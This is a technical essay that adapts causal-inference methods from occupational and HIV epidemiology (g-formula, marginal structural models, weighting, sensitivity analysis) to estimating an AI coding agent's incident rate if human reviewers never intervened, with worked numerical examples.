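James Robins trained as a doctor and co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that workers' compensation cases there kept raising the question of whether it was "more probable than not" that chemicals at work had caused a death or illness. Most biostatisticians of the time thought that only randomised trials could show causation, but it would have been unethical to assign workers to breathe harmful chemicals.

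The existing records were misleading because workers in failing health tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure. The people with the most years of exposure are therefore those who stayed healthy enough to keep working, which makes a harmful substance look safe. Adjusting for who left doesn't solve the problem, because the substance may have made them ill. Robins's 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, shows that standard analyses can underestimate the harm with or without this adjustment. Robins then used the new method to reanalyse the records of copper smelter workers who had breathed arsenic, and found that arsenic increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes combined, which the standard methods had missed.

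Human review of an agent has the same structure. A worker corresponds to a task, exposure to intervention, failing health to a warning sign, and death to an incident. But the bias arises in the opposite way, because failing health reduces a worker's later exposure, while a warning sign makes intervention more likely. Deaths are therefore concentrated among workers with little exposure, whereas incidents are concentrated among tasks with interventions, which makes useful interventions look useless.

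### The formula for any number of reviews

Suppose a task has *m* reviews. Just before review *k* the log shows the warning signs lₖ, and the reviewer then makes the choice aₖ. A bar over a letter means the whole record so far, so l̄ₖ stands for l₁ to lₖ. The incident rate under a fixed sequence of choices is

P(Y(āₘ) = 1) = Σ P(l₁) × P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) × … × P(lₘ | l̄ₘ₋₁, āₘ₋₁) × P(Y = 1 | l̄ₘ, āₘ),

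where the sum runs over every possible sequence of warning signs. For a review rule that responds to the task, each aₖ becomes the choice that the rule calls for, given the history. (The "g" refers to "generalized" treatment rules, which include rules of this kind.) With two reviews and one warning sign between them, the formula reduces to the sum that gave 8.6% for the coding agent. The reviewers' own probabilities of intervening don't appear in it, because the chosen rule has replaced them.

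The g-formula can be right even when some of its parts have no causal meaning. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe Robins's example of rubber workers exposed to formaldehyde, which irritates the eyes. Workers with sensitive eyes avoided formaldehyde jobs when they were hired and were also more likely to quit later. Lung cancer also made workers quit, and it killed them. The records included neither eye sensitivity nor lung cancer. The link between early exposure and quitting was therefore confounded, but the g-formula still gave the correct death rate because eye sensitivity did not affect who got cancer. Likewise, the formula can still be right when an agent's reviewers have unrecorded reasons for intervening, as long as those reasons are unrelated to the harm that would follow.

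The sum soon becomes impossible to calculate from counts. Ten reviews with five yes-or-no warning signs each allow 32¹⁰ histories, about a quadrillion, and almost all of them would be missing from any log.

### Simulating the workers

*Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula* (Lu, Picciotto and colleagues, 2024) estimates how limiting exposure to metalworking fluid would affect deaths from cardiovascular disease among workers at a General Motors plant in Detroit. Metalworking fluids are oils and coolants that workers breathe in as mist when machines cut metal. The data cover 9,288 people hired between 1938 and 1982 who had worked for at least three years. Follow-up began in each person's fourth year of employment and ended at death, at age 94 or at the end of 1994, for a total of 259,671 person-years. Job records and air samples provided an estimate of each person's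 exposure in each year. The analysis has no direct measure of health, so it uses leaving work as a proxy.

The method is called the parametric g-formula, because equations with a limited number of coefficients (parameters) take the place of the counts. It has four steps:

1. Fit an equation for each feature that changes over time. One gives the chance that a worker leaves this year, given age, past exposure and the rest of the history. Another gives this year's exposure.
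2. Fit an equation for the yearly chance of a cardiovascular death, and one for death from other causes, which rules out a cardiovascular death later.
3. Simulate a large group of people. Each starts with the characteristics of a real worker. The equations generate the next year's values, the program changes the exposure if the chosen rule requires it, and the result feeds into the year after.
4. Average the risk of death over the simulated people, and compare it with the average under another rule.

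Lu and colleagues capped exposure at 0.5 milligrams of fluid per cubic metre of air, the limit that a US government institute recommends. The simulation lowers a worker's exposure of 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves an exposure of 0.3 unchanged. This rule needs an equation for exposure, because the program has to generate each exposure before it can apply the cap. Similarly, a company needs a model of its reviewers to estimate what would happen if they intervened half as often, but it doesn't need one to estimate the never-intervene rate.

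Analysts usually fit each equation to all time points together, which gives it more data. *A plug-in estimator of the non-iterative conditional expectation g-formula* (2026), for example, uses the same coefficients at nine successive time points and takes the starting values directly from the data. Using the same coefficients assumes that causes work the same way at every time point, an assumption that *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) states for hospital patients.

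### Working backwards from the outcome

Five warning signs require five equations besides the one for harm, and an error in any of them can spoil the simulation. Zivich, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical sandwich variance estimator for iterated conditional expectation g-computation*, explain a version that needs equations only for the outcome. It rewrites the g-formula as averages within averages. For two reviews,

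P(Y(a₁, a₂) = 1) = E{ E[ E(Y | L₁, a₁, L₂, a₂) | L₁, a₁ ] },

where E means "average". The innermost average is the incident rate given the full history, and each further step averages over what was not yet known at an earlier point.

In the coding example, the analyst first calculates the incident rate among tasks that had no second intervention, which is 20% with a warning and 1% without. The analyst then assigns every task the rate for its warning status. Among the 10,000 tasks with no first intervention, 4,000 are assigned 20% and 6,000 are assigned 1%, so the average is 8.6%, as before, but this calculation doesn't require a model of how warnings arise. With more reviews, the analyst fits one regression per review, starting with the last review and working back to the first. Each new regression predicts the values produced by the one fitted just before it.

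The analyst can fit each regression to all tasks or only to those that have followed the rule so far. Zivich and colleagues note that the second option avoids assumptions about how earlier interventions affect the outcome, but leaves less data. It may leave very little for estimating the never-intervene rate of a closely watched agent. Lu and colleagues add that the backward method is less suited to a rule like the exposure cap, because it doesn't simulate what the exposure would have been. The backward method also produces no simulated histories to compare with the real ones.

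### Comparing the simulation with the record

Epidemiologists call a simulation without any cap the natural course, and they check it against the observed data. For a reviewed agent, the natural course should reproduce the as-reviewed rate and how often warnings and interventions occurred at each step.

Lu and colleagues fitted 20 sets of equations to the same variables. In 17 of them, simulated cardiovascular deaths closely followed the recorded deaths. But comparing only deaths would have missed serious errors in some of these 17. One severely underestimated exposure, so a simulated cap would have affected far fewer person-years than a real one.

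The choice of equations also changed the estimate. Lu and colleagues sorted the sets of equations into four groups by how well all the simulated variables matched the record. In the best group, the cap reduced the risk of cardiovascular death by age 60 by 2% to 4%. Across all 20 sets, the estimates ran from an 8% reduction to a 4% increase. The 8% reduction came from a set with moderate mismatches, and a researcher who wanted a large effect could have reported that one alone. Choosing a set by its AIC, a standard statistical score that favours close fit and few coefficients, would not have solved the problem, because the set with the best total score had the worst overall match.

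Published studies rarely give readers enough information to judge this. Lu and colleagues reviewed 86 studies that applied the parametric g-formula to long-term observational data. Sixty-three compared the simulated outcome with the recorded one in some way, but only 25 compared every variable at every time point. Every study up to 2017 reported some comparison for the outcome, but a growing share since then has reported little or none.

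Even a perfect match is limited evidence that the estimated never-intervene rate is right, because it tests the equations only under the reviewing that took place. When reviewers intervened in every warned task of the coding example, the log had no warned tasks without an intervention. A regression that filled this gap put the never-intervene rate at 2.6% instead of 8.6%, yet it would pass the check because it reproduces the as-reviewed rate exactly. The check also can't detect unrecorded reasons for intervening, which can change the true never-intervene rate without changing any count in the log.

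A mismatch is more informative, since it means at least one equation is wrong. It doesn't show which one, because an error in the equation for leaving work, say, also distorts the exposures that depend on it.

### The g-null paradox

Simple equations can produce an effect where none exists, and more data only makes the false effect look more certain. In the coding example with hidden misreadings, where correcting the plan prevented no harm, the g-formula gave the same rate with and without a correction only because two changes cancelled. The equations have to reproduce that cancellation, and simple ones usually can't. Suppose an analyst fits a linear equation for harm to the tasks that reviewers left alone at the second look, with one term for the warning and one for the correction. The g-formula then gives a rate of 8.1% without a correction and 9.1% with one, so a correction that has no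 effect seems to cause harm.

Robins and Wasserman (2013), in *Estimation of Effects of Sequential Treatments by Reparameterizing Directed Acyclic Graphs*, a paper first presented in 1997, proved that the problem can be unavoidable. Their example is a trial in which patients receive two doses, a₁ and a₂, of the HIV drug AZT. The first dose can cause anaemia, and the outcome is the amount of virus in the blood. The patient's underlying immune health, which nobody measures, affects both. The analyst uses two very common models, a straight-line equation for the virus and a logistic (S-shaped) curve for the chance of anaemia, p(a₁). Putting them into the g-formula gives an average outcome of

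θ₀ + θ₁a₁ + θ₂a₂ + θ₃ × p(a₁).

If the drug has no effect on the virus, this must be the same at every dose. But θ₁a₁ is a straight line and θ₃ × p(a₁) is a curve, and a line can't cancel a curve over a whole range of doses. The result is flat only if θ₃ is zero, meaning anaemia doesn't predict the virus, or if p(a₁) is flat, meaning the drug doesn't cause anaemia. Neither is true here, so at least one of the models must be wrong before anyone collects data. As the trial grows, the probability of finding a false effect approaches 1. Robins and Wasserman add that including a few interaction terms doesn't solve the problem.

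A reviewer either intervenes or doesn't, so the line has to offset the curve at only two points instead of everywhere. In the coding example, adding one interaction term between warning and correction lets the equation match all the counts and restores 8.6% in both cases. But with ten reviews and several warning signs, no log could contain enough data to estimate every such term.

In *Revisiting the g-null paradox*, McGrath, Young and Hernán (2021) note that researchers often dismiss the paradox. Those who find an effect cite earlier evidence that it is real, while those who find none argue that the paradox evidently caused no problem. McGrath and colleagues reply that simple equations can contradict each other whether or not the treatment works, so what matters is the size of the error. They simulated data sets of 10,000 people in which the treatment had no effect on the outcome, which averaged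 500.

For a yes-or-no treatment with the longest follow-up, the simplest equations, which reduced each person's warning signs to an average, produced a false effect of 21 points. Almost none of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value of zero. Equations with a separate term for each past warning sign had an error of 1 point, and 94% of their intervals contained zero. But when the treatment was a dose, even these equations were off by about 14 points. I think the paradox is a strong reason to use detailed equations, but not a reason to abandon the g-formula for yes-or-no interventions.

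*Parameterizing and Simulating from Causal Models* (2021) offers another reply, which is to specify the treatment effect directly and build the rest of the model around it, so that "no effect" always remains possible. Robins had responded to the paradox by inventing first structural nested models, which describe the effect of each treatment given the history so far, and then marginal structural models. When researchers assign treatment at random with known probabilities, they can also test for an effect without modelling warnings or harm. Robins and Wasserman describe such a test, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

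Neural networks might help here because they can learn complicated relationships without anyone specifying an equation. Rein, Hernan and colleagues tested them on simulated HIV patients in *Deep Learning Methods for the Noniterative Conditional Expectation G-Formula for Causal Inference* (2024). With 10,000 patients and complex histories, the networks' average error in the never-treat risk was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the better of two sets of ordinary equations. But the networks did slightly worse than the simplest equations on the ratio between the always-treat and never-treat risks. Rein and colleagues also leave confidence intervals to future work.

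McGrath and colleagues doubt that machine learning alone is a reasonable fix. *Causal Inference* explains that, for a treatment given once, an error in the predicted outcome can carry over in full to the g-formula's estimate. "Doubly robust" methods add a model of who gets treated, and their error depends on the product of the two models' errors, which is small if both models are fairly good.

### Modelling an agent's log

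To simulate an agent that nobody interrupts, an analyst would need an equation for every warning sign that influences both the reviewers and later harm. These might include error messages, requests for wider permissions, edits outside the assigned folder and sudden changes of plan. The analyst would also need an equation for whether the task continues, since agents finish, give up or run out of time. Much of the history is text, and a reviewer may react to one odd sentence in the agent's plan. If the analyst reduces that plan to "worrying" or "not worrying", the data may lose the reason for the intervention, and exchangeability may fail.

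Pooling the steps is also riskier than pooling years of factory work. An agent at step 300 has a long record of its own work to read and may behave quite differently from an agent at step 3. A new version of the underlying model could change every equation at once. Unlike an autoworker, an agent can start again from a saved point, so a company may be able to rerun the agent instead of using the fitted equations.

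A more basic problem is that a log may contain too few tasks to show that a harm is rare enough. Suppose a log contains 800 warned tasks that reviewers left alone, and none of them ended in an incident. The true incident rate for such tasks could still be as high as 0.37%, at 95% confidence. If 40% of tasks have a warning when nobody intervenes, warned tasks alone could then cause 1.5 incidents per 1,000 tasks, which is 15 times the limit for a company that tolerates one in 10,000. An equation can give a lower figure only by using data from other histories, such as calm tasks, and assuming that harm arises in a similar way in both.

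Comparing the simulation with the record won't settle whether that assumption is right. If the log contains ten incidents, chance variation makes it compatible with any model that predicts between about 5 and 18. Bouke models attempts at harm separately from the probability that an attempt takes effect. This would help somewhat, because attempts are more common than incidents and blocked attempts still count. But we can estimate that probability only from attempts that nobody blocked, and careful reviewers leave very few of those.

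## HIV patients on zidovudine: reweighting with a marginal structural model

Weighting requires a model of the reviewers instead of the model of the agent that simulation needs. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000) presented marginal structural models and this kind of weighting in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, and applied both to zidovudine (AZT), an early HIV drug, in a companion paper.

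### Sicker men got the drug

In *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000) used data from the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study. The study enrolled 5,622 homosexual and bisexual men in four US metropolitan areas between 1984 and 1991, and asked them to return every six months for an examination and a blood test. The analysis covers the 2,178 men who were HIV-positive, had no AIDS-defining illness and were not yet on antiretroviral drugs when follow-up began. Over a median of 69 months, 1,296 of them started zidovudine and 750 died.

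Men tended to start the drug after their CD4 count had fallen. A low count also predicts death, and taking the drug changes later counts. The CD4 count therefore plays the same role as the coding agent's stray edits.

The table gives the death rate on zidovudine divided by the death rate off it, from four analyses of the same men.

| Analysis | Mortality ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
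| Adjusted for health at the start | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 |
| Ordinary regression that adds current health | 0.4 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Weighted, marginal structural model | 0.7 | 0.6–1.0 |

If the first row showed a causal effect, zidovudine would more than triple the death rate. Adjusting for health at the start removes only part of the error, because treatment also depended on what happened to the men afterwards. A company would make the same mistake if it adjusted for how hard each task looked at the start but not for warning signs that appeared during the work.

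The third row doesn't measure the drug's overall effect, although it looks like a stronger version of the fourth. It compares men with the same current blood counts, which earlier treatment had already changed. Hernán and colleagues give bone marrow stem cells as an example of an unmeasured factor that affects both the red blood cell count and survival. Holding current health fixed makes the drug look better here than the weighted analysis does, whereas holding the warning fixed in the coding example hid a real benefit. The error can go in either direction, so no rule of thumb can correct for it.

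A later study of HIV-infected children, *The Effect of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy*, found a similar pattern with a combination of drugs. The ratio was 1.38 without adjustment, 0.73 after adjustment for health at the start, and 0.17 after weighting. The interval for the weighted ratio runs from 0.05 to 0.64, so the study is much better evidence that the drugs help than of how much they help.

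### Modelling each decision

Hernán and colleagues divided the follow-up into months and assumed that a man who started zidovudine stayed on it. That left one kind of decision to model, whether a man who had not yet started would start this month. They fitted a logistic regression to the 85,116 person-months in which that question arose:

logit P(Aₖ = 0 | Āₖ₋₁ = 0, L̄ₖ) = α₀(k) + α₁Lₖ + α₂V.

Logit *p* means log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and Aₖ is 1 if the man is on the drug in month *k*. V is his age and health at the start of follow-up. Lₖ contains his latest blood counts, his symptoms and whether he has developed an AIDS-defining illness. α₀(k) lets the chance of starting the drug change over time. Too few men started in any one month to estimate a separate value for each month, so Hernán and colleagues used a smooth curve. They could also have held α₀(k) constant within three-month windows.

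We then multiply the monthly probabilities. Suppose the model gives a man a 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90 chance of staying off the drug in his first three months. If he stays off throughout, the probability of his history is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.86. If he starts in the third month, the probability is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.095 and doesn't change after that.

One divided by this probability would be a valid weight, but such weights vary enormously. Two years into follow-up they ran from 1.06 to 500, so one man could stand for 500. Stabilised weights replace the 1 on top with a second probability, which comes from the same regression without the changing health measures:

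SW(t) = ∏ₖ P(Aₖ = aₖ | āₖ₋₁, V) / P(Aₖ = aₖ | āₖ₋₁, l̄ₖ),

where ∏ₖ means the product over all months up to *t*. If changes in health had no influence on treatment, the top and bottom would be equal and every weight would be 1. At two years the stabilised weights ran from 0.14 to 6.67. Unstabilised weights gave nearly the same mortality ratio, 0.76, but a 95% interval about 30% wider.

Some men also dropped out of the study, perhaps because of their health. Hernán and colleagues built a second set of weights in the same way, from the probability of remaining under observation, and multiplied the first set by it. An analysis of an agent's log needs this second set too if users tend to close a session when the agent starts to go wrong.

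For an AI agent, the treatment model becomes a model of when reviewers intervene. Reviewers can intervene repeatedly, whereas these men could start the drug only once. But estimating how often the agent would cause harm if reviewers never intervened requires modelling only the first intervention, because a task stops counting towards that estimate once a reviewer intervenes.

Such a model may be easier to learn than a model of the agent, because reviewers make many decisions and incidents are rare. The coding agent's log contains 30,000 decisions about whether to make a first intervention, but only 214 incidents in tasks in which no reviewer intervened. A company can also ask its reviewers what they look at.

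The model should include everything that the reviewers react to and that also predicts harm. It should leave out features that affect only the reviewers' decisions. If a strict reviewer and a lenient one receive tasks at random, including the reviewer's name would produce huge weights for the few risky tasks that the strict reviewer let through. Without the name, the estimate is still valid and relies mostly on risky tasks that the lenient reviewer let through. But if the strict reviewer gets the dangerous tasks, the name is a confounder and must be included, unless the log already records what made those tasks dangerous.

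Small errors in the reviewer model compound over a long task. If, at each of 20 reviews, the model overstates by 5% the chance that the reviewer leaves a certain kind of task alone, the weight for an untouched task of that kind is too small by a factor of about 2.7.

### Fitting the model of harm

The marginal structural model in the zidovudine study describes the chance of dying in a given month, had everyone followed the treatment history ā:

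logit P(Dₜ(ā) = 1 | Dₜ₋₁(ā) = 0, V) = β₀(t) + β₁aₜ₋₁ + β₂V,

where Dₜ(ā) is 1 if the man would have died by month *t*. Hernán and colleagues estimated it by a weighted logistic regression on all 143,194 person-months. V appears in the equation because the stabilised weights leave differences in V uncorrected. Deaths are rare in any single month, so exp(β₁) is close to the ratio of the death rates. The estimate of β₁ was −0.301, which gives 0.74.

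In this model, "no effect" means β₁ = 0, so the g-null paradox doesn't arise. But the equation assumes that only current treatment matters, and that a man's first month on zidovudine changes his risk by the same ratio as his fiftieth. For an agent, the equivalent assumption would be that a correction at step 3 protects equally well at step 4 and at step 300, which is hard to believe.

A company also needs a rate, which can't be calculated from the ratio of 0.74 alone. The analyst has to set every aₜ to 0 in the whole equation and calculate the risk λₜ for each step. The risk over the task is then 1 − ∏ₜ(1 − λₜ), averaged over the values of V. With a constant risk of 0.1% per step, a task of 40 steps has a 3.9% chance of an incident.

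Stabilising the weights improves precision only when one equation pools different sequences of interventions, as the zidovudine model did. In the coding example, stabilising multiplies the weights of untouched tasks by 0.31, the share of all tasks that nobody touched. The weight falls from 10 to 3.1 for tasks with a warning and from 2.22 to 0.69 for tasks without one. Because every weight is multiplied by the same number, neither the 8.6% estimate nor its sampling error changes.

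Ordinary software can give standard errors that are too large or too small for weighted data, because it treats a man's weighted months as independent. In the zidovudine study they were too small. With unstabilised weights, the software's interval for the mortality ratio was 0.71 to 0.80. The correct interval was 0.54 to 1.05, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Hernán and colleagues therefore used robust standard errors, which allow for correlation between records of the same man. Under the method's assumptions, and in large samples, intervals based on these errors contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

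For an agent, each cluster should contain at least one whole task. If one reviewer's habits or one faulty code base affects hundreds of tasks, those tasks should form a single cluster, which can widen the interval considerably.

### Checking the weights

Stabilised weights should average about 1, and the treatment weights in the zidovudine study averaged 1.01 at two years. An average far from 1 suggests that the treatment model is wrong or that one of the choices is very rare for some histories. Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, recommends checking at every time point, since a problem may appear only later in follow-up.

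It also helps to check the average weight for each sequence of interventions separately. When the coding agent's reviewers intervened in every warned task, the tasks with no interventions were all calm. Their stabilised weights average 0.6 because the other 40% of the population they should represent is missing. The average over all tasks without a first intervention is 0.78, which is closer to 1 and makes the problem look smaller.

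Another check is balance, which means that after weighting, tasks with an intervention at a given review should have the same mix of earlier warning signs as tasks without one. Among the coding agent's tasks without a first intervention, the correct weights give a warning rate of 40% both for tasks where the reviewer intervened at the second look and for tasks where the reviewer did not.

Spreafico treats stabilised weights of 20 or more as a sign that some choices are too rare. Large weights are likely when follow-up is long. After seven years, the least probable treatment history in the zidovudine study had an estimated probability of 0.001, which gives an unstabilised weight of 1,000. If reviewers intervene at 10% of the looks where a task seems risky, a task that seems risky at 30 looks has only a 4% chance of receiving no intervention, and an unstabilised weight of about 24.

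An unrecorded reason for intervening can pass all these checks, because it can leave every count in the log, and so every weight, unchanged.

### Truncating large weights

Analysts often limit the largest weights so that a few records don't dominate the result. One way is to set every weight above the 99th percentile to the 99th percentile, and every weight below the 1st percentile to the 1st. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* describes another way, keeping the estimated probabilities between limits such as 0.05 and 0.95. Both methods make the estimate less variable but add a bias that more data won't remove.

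In the coding example, this bias lowers the estimate. Suppose an analyst cuts the weight of 10 for warned, untouched tasks to 5. Those tasks now represent 4,000 tasks instead of 8,000, and the estimated never-intervene rate falls from 8.6% to 5.75%. The sampling error shrinks from about 1.1 percentage points to 0.8, so the interval is narrower, but it excludes the true rate. If the analyst cuts the weight to 2.22, the same as for the calm tasks, the estimate is 3.45%, the same as with no weighting.

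Spreafico simulated the problem for HIV patients who could start treatment at any of a series of check-ups. In one scenario with 500 patients, nine in ten were certain to start treatment as soon as a check-up found a CD4 count below 400. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated data sets. The typical error combines bias with random scatter. The last column converts the average estimated intercept into a risk.

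| Truncation | Treatment coefficient (truth: −1.5) | Typical error of the coefficient | Untreated risk of death in first period (truth: 4.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.82 | 0.97 | 3.9% |
| 1st and 99th percentiles | −1.24 | 0.64 | 2.9% |
| 5th and 95th percentiles | −0.27 | 1.32 | 1.3% |

Mild truncation improved the estimate of the treatment's effect, but heavier truncation removed most of the estimated effect. The last column matters more to a company that wants to remove its reviewers, because it corresponds to the risk with no intervention. The estimate of that risk was already too low without truncation and fell further with each heavier level of truncation. The same will usually happen with agents, because the largest weights tend to belong to risky tasks that reviewers happened to let through.

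Bembom and van der Laan (2008), in *Data-adaptive selection of the truncation level for Inverse-Probability-of-Treatment-Weighted estimators*, use the data to choose the cut-off for the weights, aiming for the best balance of bias and variance. In a real data set, their procedure improved efficiency by an estimated 7%, enough to make a non-significant result significant. An analyst who picked the cut-off by hand could produce such a change on purpose, so it is safer to report the estimate at several cut-offs and with no cut-off.

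If the estimate changes a lot between cut-offs, it may be better to ask a narrower question than to choose a compromise cut-off for the weights. A company could estimate the incident rate under the rule "never intervene, except to block deletions of a production database". It would then not need logged examples of such deletions going through. Truncating the weights also changes the question, but leaves it unclear what the new question is.

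### Reasons that nobody recorded

The zidovudine estimate assumes that the records include every shared cause of treatment and death. Hernán and colleagues write that in practice this would "never be precisely or sometimes even approximately true". Sensitivity analysis can show how much an unrecorded cause of a given strength could change the estimate, but the analyst has to assume that strength.

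*Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* offers three ways to express it. The first limits how much an unrecorded reason *u* can change the probability of a decision *a*, given the recorded history *x*:

1/γ ≤ P(a | x, u) / P(a | x) ≤ γ.

With γ = 1, unrecorded reasons have no influence. In the coding example, reviewers left 20% of warned tasks alone at the second look. Setting γ to 2 means that, whatever else the reviewers noticed, the chance of leaving a particular warned task alone was between 10% and 40%. The incident rate of warned tasks without intervention could then be anywhere from 10% to 40%, instead of exactly 20%. If calm tasks raise no such problem, the never-intervene rate lies between

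0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6% and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 40% = 16.6%.

At γ = 1.8 the upper limit is exactly the 15.0% found earlier, when reviewers acted on unrecorded signs of danger.

The second way sets a limit on the error in the average outcome directly. If the analyst believes that unrecorded reasons shift the never-intervene rate by at most 3 points, the range is 5.6% to 11.6%. This is easy to calculate, but the analyst has to guess nearly the whole answer.

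The third way assumes that unrecorded reasons affect only some of the tasks. Suppose reviewers discuss a quarter of the warned tasks with a colleague, off the record, and these tasks otherwise resemble the rest. Applying γ = 2 to that quarter alone narrows the range to 7.6%–10.6%. This version is attractive because a company could learn the size of such a group by asking its reviewers.

Limits from different methods aren't interchangeable. *A Risk-Ratio-Based Marginal Sensitivity Model for Causal Effects in Observational Studies* (2023) describes the popular marginal sensitivity model, which compares the odds of treatment with and without knowledge of the unrecorded cause. The coding agent's reviewers had overall odds of 4 to 1 of intervening in a warned task, but 8 to 1 if the task was heading for an incident, a ratio of 2. An older method by Paul Rosenbaum compares two tasks with the same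 record, which gives the ratio of about 2.7 found earlier. The same hidden skill therefore measures 1.8, 2 or 2.7 depending on the method, so a limit of 2 is looser than necessary on one scale and too strict on another.

The possible error compounds over repeated reviews. If an unrecorded reason can change the probability by a factor of 1.2 at each of ten reviews, the weight for a whole task could be wrong by a factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6. If the estimated never-intervene rate were 1%, the true rate could then be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* examines each stage separately to find the points in follow-up where hidden causes would bias the estimate most. For an agent, recording reviewers' reasons would help most at those points.

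The E-value, on which that work builds, answers a different question from the company's. For a risk ratio RR above 1 it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Warned tasks without a second intervention have four times the incident rate of those with one, so E is about 7.5. An unrecorded feature could explain away the whole benefit only if it had a risk ratio of at least 7.5 with both the reviewers' choice and the harm, or a stronger link with one to make up for a weaker link with the other. E addresses the possibility that reviewers mistakenly step into harmless tasks, but a company that plans to remove its reviewers should worry more that they are better at spotting danger than the log suggests.

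Other tools deal with the time until harm occurs. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) uses two numbers, one for the hidden cause's link with the outcome and one for its link with treatment. Their contributions multiply, so the hidden cause creates no error if either link is absent. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2026) derives tighter limits than an earlier method, but assumes that the hidden cause does not affect when observation stops. That assumption would fail if users close a session for the same unlogged reason that makes reviewers nervous.

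A company can't count on getting a narrower range by asking what happens if its reviewers step in slightly less often instead of never. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* shows that, even with a single decision, the limits for the first question can be narrower or wider than those for the second.

The analyst still has to choose γ, and can base the choice on how strongly a recorded warning sign influenced reviewers. Among the coding agent's tasks without a first intervention, reviewers left 62% alone at the second look, but only 20% of those with a warning. If the log had not included the warning, the analyst would have seen only the 62%, which is 3.1 times the rate for warned tasks. If some other, unrecorded reason influenced reviewers' choices among warned tasks as strongly, the never-intervene rate could be anywhere from 3.2% to 25.4%.

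An analyst may choose a strength for the hidden causes and calculate the most they could lower the estimate. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) points out that the choice of strength can itself count as an assumption. A company can instead start from the highest incident rate it will accept and ask how strong the hidden causes would have to be for the true rate to exceed it. If the coding company tolerates at most 10%, it has to rule out any γ above about 1.2. γ would exceed that limit if reviewers let through fewer than 17% of the warned tasks that were heading for an incident, compared with 20% of warned tasks overall.

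## Intensive care patients: when looking itself depends on earlier trouble

The coding agent's reviewers looked at every task twice, and the men in the zidovudine study had a check-up due every six months. Measurements in intensive care are less regular. Staff record quick readings, such as breathing rate, more often than ones that need a laboratory, and they test a patient more often when the last result was bad or when they are about to start a treatment. Statisticians call this informative monitoring, because how often a patient is measured is a clue to how ill they are. A company with too many agent runs to read will probably do the same and read the suspicious ones first. Many of the other runs will then have no warning signs on record, some of them only because nobody checked.

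Analysts often fill such gaps with the last recorded value. Pirondini, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies*, show that this can bias both weighting and the g-formula, and that including the decision to measure in the history largely removes the bias.

### The true state, the record and the decision to measure

Pirondini and colleagues use three variables for each health measure. L\* is the patient's true state. N is 1 if staff measured it and 0 if they didn't. L is the value in the record, which equals L\* if staff measured it and otherwise repeats the last recorded value.

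The coding agent example shows why N matters. In the 10,000 tasks where nobody corrected the plan, the agent strayed from its folder 4,000 times. Suppose now that reviewers look at a random half of these tasks, and a warning enters the log only if a reviewer looks. For the other half, the log repeats the "no warning" entry from the first review. Reviewers who look still intervene in 80% of tasks with a warning and 10% of those without one, and they never intervene in a task they haven't looked at.

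The log marks 8,000 tasks "no warning", but nobody read 5,000 of them, and 2,000 of those unread tasks contain stray edits. Among the tasks marked "no warning", 1% of those with an intervention end in an incident, compared with 5.9% of those without. An analyst would conclude that intervening in calm tasks prevents most of their incidents, but it prevents none.

The mistake arises because an intervention proves that somebody looked, so "no warning" is then true. If nobody intervened, the task may simply be unread. In a causal diagram, the trouble runs along the path

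A ← N → L ← L\* → Y.

Looking (N) makes an intervention (A) possible and affects what the log shows (L). The true state (L\*) also affects the log, and it causes harm (Y). Looks were random here, so overall they are unrelated to the true state. Among tasks with the same log entry, however, the two are related, because a task marked "no warning" is certainly calm only if somebody read it. Adjusting for L alone therefore opens a path between intervention and harm that was closed before.

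Adding N to the history closes it again. The g-formula then has three groups: 20% of tasks are read and warned, 30% are read and calm, and 50% are unread. The never-intervene rate is

0.2 × 20% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 8.6% = 8.6%,

which is correct. Without N the answer is 8.7%. That error is small only because reviewers seldom interrupt calm tasks. If they stopped half of the calm tasks they read, it would be 9.5%.

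The analyst doesn't need to know the true state of the unread tasks, because reviewers can't react to something they haven't seen. Kreif, Sofrygin and colleagues (2018) make the same argument about laboratory tests that a doctor never ordered in *Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study*. They recommend recording that the test didn't happen instead of guessing its result. The argument fails if the doctor saw a result that never reached the database, or if a reviewer skimmed a run without logging the review.

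### Testing the remedy on simulated patients

Pirondini and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 3,000 patients, each followed for up to five time points. Staff were more likely to measure a patient whose last recorded value was bad or who was already on a ventilator, and a measurement made ventilation more likely. The true survival rates came from a separate simulation of a million patients per strategy. The table shows the average error at the fifth time point, in percentage points, first without N and then with N. "Early" means ventilation for the first three periods, and "wait" means none for the first two.

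| Strategy | True survival | Weighting | g-formula | Targeted maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ventilate | 21.3% | +3.2 / +0.3 | +2.1 / −0.6 | +2.4 / −0.1 |
| Always ventilate | 54.2% | −1.9 / −0.1 | −3.7 / −0.3 | −2.0 / +0.6 |
| Early | 53.9% | −1.4 / 0.0 | −4.0 / −0.3 | −1.5 / +0.5 |
| Wait | 25.4% | +2.5 / +0.2 | +2.4 / +0.1 | +1.5 / 0.0 |

Without N, all three methods underestimate the benefit of ventilation. They also make untreated patients look safer than they are, whereas the same omission made the unreviewed coding agent look slightly more dangerous. An analyst therefore can't assume that the omission will overstate the risk.

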